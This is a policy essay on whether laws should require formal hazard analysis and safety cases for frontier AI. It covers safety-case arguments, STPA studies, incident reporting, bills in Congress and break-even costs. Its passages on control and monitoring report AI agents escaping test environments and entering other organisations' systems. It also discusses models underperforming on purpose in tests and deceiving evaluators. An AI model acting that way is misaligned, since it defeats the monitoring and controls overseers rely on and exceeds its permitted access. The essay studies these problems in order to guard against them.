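OpenAI also announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It goes beyond what SB 53 requires, but OpenAI chose the assessors.

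### A safety case for a model

Researchers had been proposing AI safety cases for some time before OpenAI adopted the idea. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) suggested that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. Their safety case has four parts: the scope (which model and how it is used), the objective the model has to meet, the evidence, and the arguments connecting the evidence to the objective.

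Clymer and colleagues, also in 2024, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. The developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more advanced systems, that credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

An argument from inability might look like this. A developer wants to release a model, and the objective is that it will not let an unskilled person break into a well-protected company network. Under that stand narrower claims:

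- An intruder has to find a flaw, exploit it and move through the network unnoticed. Evidence: the opinion of security specialists.
- The model cannot do all of this. Evidence: 200 attempts on a practice network, none successful.
- The testers saw the best the model can do. Evidence: they gave it extra training and good tools, and checked that it was not failing on purpose.
- Users cannot make the model much more capable. Evidence: nobody outside the company can copy or retrain it.

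The second claim is weaker than it looks, because by the rule of three, 200 failed attempts in a row show only that the success rate is probably below 1.5 per cent. At that rate, 1,000 attempts after release would produce about 15 break-ins. A reviewer should therefore ask how many attempts real attackers could make. The third claim is probably the hardest to support, because a model that lacks a capability and one that has it but underperforms when tested would produce the same clean result.

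Developers can no longer make this argument for the strongest models. OpenAI judges that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A safety case for such a model has to rely on controls or on the model's trustworthiness, and engineers have much less experience measuring either.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI safety cases should draw more on how other industries write them. It works through a basic argument about two hazards: a model that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well only because it is being tested or trained. Listing component failures would be a poor way to find the second hazard, since the model would pass every test.

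### STPA and FMEA applied to AI

A few researchers have tried the older methods on AI systems. In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people in the industry about how they manage social and ethical risks, and asked for their first reactions to STPA and FMEA. The answers suggested that both methods could usefully structure this work but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The researchers called for others to test whether the methods are effective.

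In a second study that year, *Beyond the ML Model*, many of the same researchers carried out both analyses themselves on systems that generate images from written descriptions. They examined how training data is prepared, how one model is connected to another, and how people use the result. Many of the problems they found came from interactions, such as those between two models or between development teams, and testing the model alone would tend to miss them. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) then applied STPA to three systems, ranging from a simple statistical model to one that generates text, and found that the method needed only a few adaptations.

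*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is closer to the concerns of frontier developers. Mylius applied STPA to an imaginary company that uses a possibly untrustworthy model internally, a case for which other researchers had already sketched a safety case. The analysis produced a list of unsafe commands, and a less structured search might miss some of their causes. Mylius also observed that frontier companies had published thresholds and safeguards but had not described in detail any structured way of finding hazards.

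At least one of them, OpenAI, had done something similar earlier. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes work done there on Codex, a model that writes software. The hazards included users trusting the generated code too much. This is the only one of these studies in which a developer analysed its own commercial product.

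All of this evidence is about finding hazards, and it is weaker than the comparisons of STPA with HAZOP and FMEA in other industries. The researchers mostly chose the system and did the analysis themselves, without a second team or a known flaw to look for. An analysis of an imaginary company can't lead to any fixes, and the studies of real systems cover what the methods can find but not how many of those hazards a developer then removed.

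OpenAI's September incident would make a good test case for STPA. STPA analysts ask when a command could come too late, and in this incident the command to stop came too late. The monitors detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work went on for about two and a half hours. OpenAI now pauses a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

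Even 35 seconds may be long when many agents run at once. OpenAI has run 10,000 agents together on a single mathematics problem, and that many agents would do about 97 hours of combined work in 35 seconds. An STPA team could ask how much damage the agents could do in that time. A fair test would give the team only the documents from before 20 September.

### Incidents that nobody has compared

No study appears to have linked STPA, FMEA or safety cases to fewer AI incidents. The rarity of accidents is a weaker reason for this gap in AI than it is for nuclear reactors. According to EconoTimes, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents allegedly escaped from test environments. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed an incident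 of its own. In the solvent tank calculation, 71 fires across two groups were enough to detect a halving of the rate.

Escapes would still be hard to count. Companies may define them differently, and a company that starts monitoring every model will find escapes it used to miss, just as a chemical plant that encourages reporting seems to have more near misses. Escapes also tend to come from the same few systems and weaknesses, so 80 of them may provide much less information than 80 separate fires.

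The new laws will supply only some of the missing data. From 2027 California has to publish a yearly summary of the incidents that companies report under SB 53. But most of the law's incident categories require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. An escape that harms nobody counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Many of the 80 incidents may not meet that definition, so the summary could leave out most of the near misses.

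## Should the law require formal hazard analysis of frontier AI?

Europe, California and New York already require frontier developers to assess some of their risks, or soon will, but they let developers choose the method. A stricter law could require formal hazard analysis, as OSHA does for chemical plants. The evidence from other industries is too thin to show that such a mandate would prevent AI accidents, but it is more useful for deciding what a mandate should contain.

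### The case for a mandate

Researchers who want AI developers to use these methods have mostly tried to persuade the companies. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories and suggested ten that developers could use. They warn that these are not enough and that companies also need to test their models for dangerous abilities. But they see no excuse for a company whose work poses catastrophic risks to skip the easy step of looking at what other industries do.

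Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who led the hazard analysis of Codex, argued in 2023 that developers should define where and how people will use an AI system before assessing its risks, as engineers do for self-driving cars. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology draws on Leveson's work to argue that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and organisations around the software. If either is right, testing a model by itself misses much of the danger.

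Koessler and Schuett also cite a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. In it, 98 per cent agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, and 94 per cent wanted an assessment before training too. But a company can assess risks without any formal method, so the survey doesn't show that these experts would support a law requiring one.

A practical argument for a mandate is that hazards are easier to remove early. Adding a second sensor to the drawing of a solvent tank takes an hour, while fitting one later may mean draining the tank. This advantage is less certain for software. Menzies and colleagues (2017) studied 171 software projects and found no general tendency for faults found later to take longer to fix. For an AI developer, though, the repair may be the smallest part of the disruption. OpenAI's September escape began with one incorrect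 setting, and the company then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days.

Supporters also point to other industries. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of one of the bills now before Congress, who says AI companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide release. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) points out that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. This fairly answers the claim that regulation would destroy the AI industry, but it doesn't show that hazard analysis made the other industries safe.

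The best argument for requiring hazard analysis now is that evidence of whether it prevents accidents comes from accidents. It took 71 tank fires to detect that the rate of fires had halved. Even two AI catastrophes would be too many to wait for before deciding.

### The case against

The same lack of evidence can also be an argument against requiring hazard analysis. If nobody knows whether it prevents accidents, a legislator could reasonably spend the money on something that worked when it was tested, such as inspections. Provan and Rae would add that the paperwork takes people away from other work. At an AI company, the people best able to write a hazard analysis are probably the ones who test the models and build the monitoring.

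A mandate could also give false assurance, as the Nimrod safety case did. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has a similar worry about AI. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, a collection of views, quotes his concern that writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. This is close to Leveson's objection, and it applies less to an FMEA or STPA, in which the analyst looks for what could go wrong.

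Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, also doubts that companies could write good enough safety cases for AI that outperforms the best human experts. A high-assurance safety case would be an auditable argument that such a system poses very little risk of an existential catastrophe. The company would have to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments, which Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to manage within four years. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. He puts the chance that companies will make such a case before they deploy these systems at less than 20 per cent.

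If he is right, a law that demanded a high-assurance case would act as a ban until somebody could write one. A regulator under pressure to avoid a ban might accept weaker cases and call them adequate. An AI company that needed a safety case to release a model would also find it much harder to admit a danger than the NHS teams did. A law would therefore need to set out what happens when a company reports that it can't show its model is safe, because otherwise few companies will report it.

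Regulators may lack the skill to tell a good analysis from a bad one. Even after their STPA training, NRC staff had no criteria for judging whether another team was competent to do an analysis. An AI regulator would have the same problem with a newer technology.

### What carries over to AI

The parts of hazard analysis that depend on failure rates will carry over badly to frontier AI. A valve maker may have records from thousands of valves, but nobody has seen a new AI model's worst failures. Koessler and Schuett think fault trees and event trees may be too simplistic on their own, and their ten techniques don't include FMEA or HAZOP either. They strongly recommend risk matrices, which rank hazards by likelihood and consequence. But these rankings may be unreliable, since the two London hospital teams gave the same drug errors very different scores.

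A fault tree can still be useful without numbers. Its minimal cut sets show where one failure is enough to cause an accident, as when a shared software service defeated two of OpenAI's protections in July. An engineer can remove that weakness without knowing how likely a model is to exploit it.

The speed of AI development is another difficulty. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now produce most of the leading developers' software. The NRC team met weekly for five months to analyse one reactor protection system. A company that spent five months analysing each model might finish after it had trained the next one.

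But much of what needs analysing changes more slowly than the model. The containers that models run in, the permissions that staff give them and the procedure for shutting them down may stay the same for several models. A team could analyse these once and then check what each new model changes. The check would have to be thorough, because a container that held the last model may not hold a more capable one. Boeing made MCAS more powerful without revisiting its original hazard classification, and an AI company could make the same mistake.

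AI models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) reports that a researcher at a leading lab told Axios that models smarter than people would be able to "trick us successfully", and that many existing safety schemes would then stop working. This is a problem for tests, and for any hazard analysis that uses their results as evidence. But in an STPA, the analyst can assume that the model may give any command it is able to give, then ask what would stop the harmful ones. The analysis then concerns the controls, so it doesn't rely on the model behaving honestly in tests.

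Even so, a model or a human attacker can look for a route that the analyst missed. Physical hazards in other industries, such as sludge blocking a sensor in a tank, don't adapt in this way. There, an analysis that finds 80 per cent of the equally likely causes of an accident could prevent up to 80 per cent of those accidents. Against a capable adversary it might prevent far fewer, because the adversary can switch to a cause in the other 20 per cent.

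Hazard analysis looks most promising for ordinary faults in software and organisations. OpenAI's two escapes involved a shared service, an incorrect setting and a stop order that came hours late. Engineers in other industries routinely look for faults like these. But the known incidents exclude any in which a model successfully hid what it was doing, so ordinary faults may make up a smaller share of the danger than of the reported incidents.

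### Naming a method or leaving it free

If a law specified STPA, the documents would be easier to compare and a regulator would know which skills to hire for. But in the Lund study, STPA missed a serious hazard that FMEA found. Koessler and Schuett give STPA only "encouraged", the weakest of their three grades of recommendation, and advise companies to use several techniques together. A method written into a statute would also be hard to replace if a better one came along.

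The law could instead require an analysis and let the company choose the method. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares this with two older approaches. A regulator can prescribe what a company does, such as pasteurising juice, or limit the result, such as the number of germs in a bottle. Under management-based regulation, the company has to study its own risks and plan how to reduce them. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this works best when companies differ too much for one rule to suit them and the regulator can't easily measure the result.

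Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, because nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe. It meets the first less clearly. The few frontier developers build similar systems, but the technology changes so quickly that a detailed rule could be out of date within a year. Developers also know far more about their systems than any regulator does, which is a reason to make them do the analysis but also to doubt what they write.

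Some evidence suggests that this kind of law can change results. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied about 31,000 American factories. Fourteen states had passed laws that required factories to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. Releases fell by roughly 30 per cent more at factories under these laws than at others, but the difference disappeared after about six years.

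In Massachusetts, for example, factories had to write a plan but did not have to carry it out, so planning may do some good even without a limit like the one in the juice rule. However, the factories reported their own releases, and states that pass such laws may differ from others in unmeasured ways. A factory manager can measure waste every month and save money by reducing it. An AI company that prevents a rare catastrophe gets no such feedback, so the effect of planning could be much smaller.

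The six-year limit might matter less for AI. One explanation for the limit is that factories ran out of cheap improvements. An AI company that keeps building new systems will keep creating new hazards, some of them cheap to fix.

### Limits and outside reviewers

A measurable limit avoids arguments about the quality of a document, but it is hard to find something to measure. A draft bill from Anthropic, leaked in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. These thresholds are precise, but someone would have to predict whether a model would exceed them, and that prediction would need to be based on something like a hazard analysis.

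Limits for safeguards are easier to set. A law could require a company to be able to stop every copy of a model within 30 seconds, or require its monitors to catch at least 95 per cent of staged escapes. An inspector could check both in an afternoon. Such limits cover only dangers that someone has already thought of, so they work better alongside a hazard analysis than in place of one.

Three bills in Congress concentrate on who checks the company. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

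| | Who tests the models | Main power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government sets safety standards and can block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without a licence |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |

Experience with offshore platforms suggests that reviewers should be able to refuse approval, since HSE's specialists sometimes forced large changes to platforms. The Nimrod's independent adviser had little effect because it signed off the safety case without reading it. So it matters who pays the independent organisations that review AI models, and whether they lose business when they refuse to approve one. Government evaluators avoid that conflict of interest, but the government would have to compete with AI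 companies to hire them.

An outside reviewer can also make a weak method more useful. If a company lists "monitoring" as the safeguard against a model escaping, an on-site evaluator can ask for a demonstration that the monitoring detects an attempt. A similar request might have exposed the gaps in pipe inspection at Chevron's Richmond refinery.

### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, bases it on five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what they would involve:

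- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
- Evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" would work inside each company.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
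- Legislation would also moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

Amodei's suggested speed limit is a wait before a much more capable model can help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days.

As Stanton describes them, none of the principles would require a particular method of hazard analysis. The proposal gets the timing right, though, because an assessment at the start of training can still change how the company contains the model. A wait of 60 days instead of 14 would also help. The NRC team met weekly for five months, and a full-time team might fit those sessions, about 20 in all, into 60 days but not into 14.

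Amodei supports a law mainly because one careless company could put the public at risk even if all the others were careful. Greenblatt expects safety cases to have only a small effect on company behaviour, particularly at less responsible companies. Amodei's reason addresses part of this doubt, because those companies are the least likely to write an honest case voluntarily.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. He wrote that big labs can afford the fixed costs, but the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

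The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If compliance costs $25 million a year whatever the company's size, that is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, 5 per cent for one that earns $500 million, and half for one that earns $50 million. But a law can exempt small developers. California's strictest duties start at $500 million in revenue, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes an early version of the FRONTIER Act whose duties depend on the developer's size. Such an exemption could leave out some risky models, though. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

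Sacks is also right that Anthropic has an interest in the rules. Karpf (2026), who wants more regulation, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei first called for a slower pace. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the company's leaked draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop a dangerous model. These are good reasons for someone other than Anthropic to write the law, but they don't show that Anthropic's proposals are wrong.

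*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure instead of an approval process. Liability has an advantage over a paperwork requirement because a company pays for the harm it causes, however good its documents look. This gives managers a reason to fix hazards as well as list them, and hazard analysis most often falls short because the listed hazards are not fixed.

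Liability works poorly for the largest accidents. A company worth $50 billion can't pay for $500 billion of damage, so it has too little reason to prevent it. Liability could also discourage honest analysis, since a written list of unfixed hazards is useful to anyone who sues. A law could keep the list from being used in court while still holding the company liable for failing to act on it. Congress can use both liability and government standards, as the SAFE AI Act does.

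### How much a mandate would have to achieve

The break-even sum that EPA did for its chemical rules also works for AI, although every figure here is invented for illustration.

Suppose eight developers each spend $25 million a year on hazard analysis and the regulator spends $50 million reviewing it, for a total of $250 million. Let p be the yearly chance of a serious accident without the mandate and L the damage it would do. The mandate pays for itself if it reduces the chance by at least this share:

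break-even reduction = cost / (p × L)

| Damage from the accident | Chance of 1 in 100 a year | Chance of 1 in 20 a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |
| $10 billion | Cannot break even | 50% |
| $100 billion | 25% | 5% |
| $1 trillion | 2.5% | 0.5% |

If an accident would cost $100 billion, the annual chance of it has to fall by 0.25 percentage points, for example from 5 per cent to 4.75 per cent or from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent.

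Whether a mandate could do this depends on every step between a finding and a prevented accident. Suppose the analysis finds 40 per cent of the dangerous hazards that the company would otherwise have missed, the company fixes half of those, and half of the fixes work when needed. The reduction is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. That is enough if the chance of a $100 billion accident is 1 in 20, but not if it is 1 in 100.

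The mandate could also delay useful models, which could cost more than the paperwork. If the delay costs the public $1 billion a year, the total cost and every percentage in the table would be five times as high. This is a reason for the company to do the analysis while it prepares and trains the model rather than afterward.

The analysis might also take people away from testing. Suppose the chance of an accident is 10 per cent a year without testing and 5 per cent with it. If hazard analysis takes so much of the testers' time that a fifth of this benefit is lost, the chance rises to 6 per cent. If the analysis then cuts that chance by a tenth, it falls only to 5.4 per cent, which is still higher than the 5 per cent with testing alone.

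The break-even calculation is also easy to abuse. With a large enough accident in the table, the break-even reduction gets close to zero, so almost any requirement seems worth having, even one that prevents no accidents. The calculation doesn't show whether spending the $250 million on more evaluators inside the companies would prevent more accidents.

### Building a test into the law

The Joint Commission, the NRC and HSE each introduced a requirement in a way that left no good comparison group. An AI law could avoid this, although there are too few frontier developers to learn much from randomly choosing which ones start early. If six companies took part and a regulator picked three at random to start early, there would be 20 ways to choose the three. Even if all three then had fewer incidents than each of the others, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of that happening by luck, and any less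 clear-cut result would prove very little.

Randomising projects inside the companies would be better. Each developer has many internal projects that use AI agents, with different permissions and containers. Suppose 20 per cent of these projects have a reportable control failure in a year, such as an agent getting access it shouldn't have, and formal hazard analysis would cut this to 10 per cent. With the same error risks as in the solvent tank calculation, a researcher would need about 200 projects with the analysis and 200 without, and the companies together may well have that many.

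Shared software could make hazard analysis look less effective than it was. If the analysis of one project leads engineers to fix a container that all the projects use, the comparison group gets safer too. Researchers could reduce this problem by randomising groups of projects that share the same systems, but they would need more projects.

A regulator could get quicker answers by planting flaws. It could add 20 realistic flaws to the documents for a real AI system, then give the documents to an analysis team without revealing where the flaws were. If the team found 14, its success rate would be 70 per cent, with a margin of error from about 46 to 88 per cent. If it also found 35 real flaws, and those were as hard to find as the planted ones, there would be about 50 real flaws in all, and the team would have missed about 15. The flaws should be planted in documents or an isolated copy of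 the system, since a hole in a working container could let a model out.

Researchers could use the same documents to compare STPA teams with FMEA teams, and both with experienced engineers who use no formal method. They could also test the regulator's reviewers on them, which would begin to show who is competent to judge an analysis.

Incident reporting should start before the other duties, to provide the baseline that researchers lacked for chemical plants. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long. If reporting began at once, researchers would at least have 18 months of data from before the mandate took effect. Companies should also report how many hours of AI activity they monitored, because better monitoring can raise the number of reported incidents even when safety hasn't worsened.

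It would be especially useful for the incident form to record whether the company's hazard analysis had listed the hazard beforehand. If most incidents involved hazards that no one had listed, the method or the analysts would need to improve. If companies had listed the hazards but not fixed them, a better method would make little difference, and the regulator should press for the fixes. If a company had made a fix and it failed, that would suggest poor testing of safeguards.

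Congress could also make the requirement expire after perhaps five years and decide in advance which results would justify renewing it. For example, renewal might require that analysis teams find at least half of the planted flaws and clearly more than engineers working without a formal method, and that companies fix most of the serious hazards reported. Without such targets, the regulator could end up asking the companies and its own inspectors whether they liked the system, as the British offshore review did in 2019.
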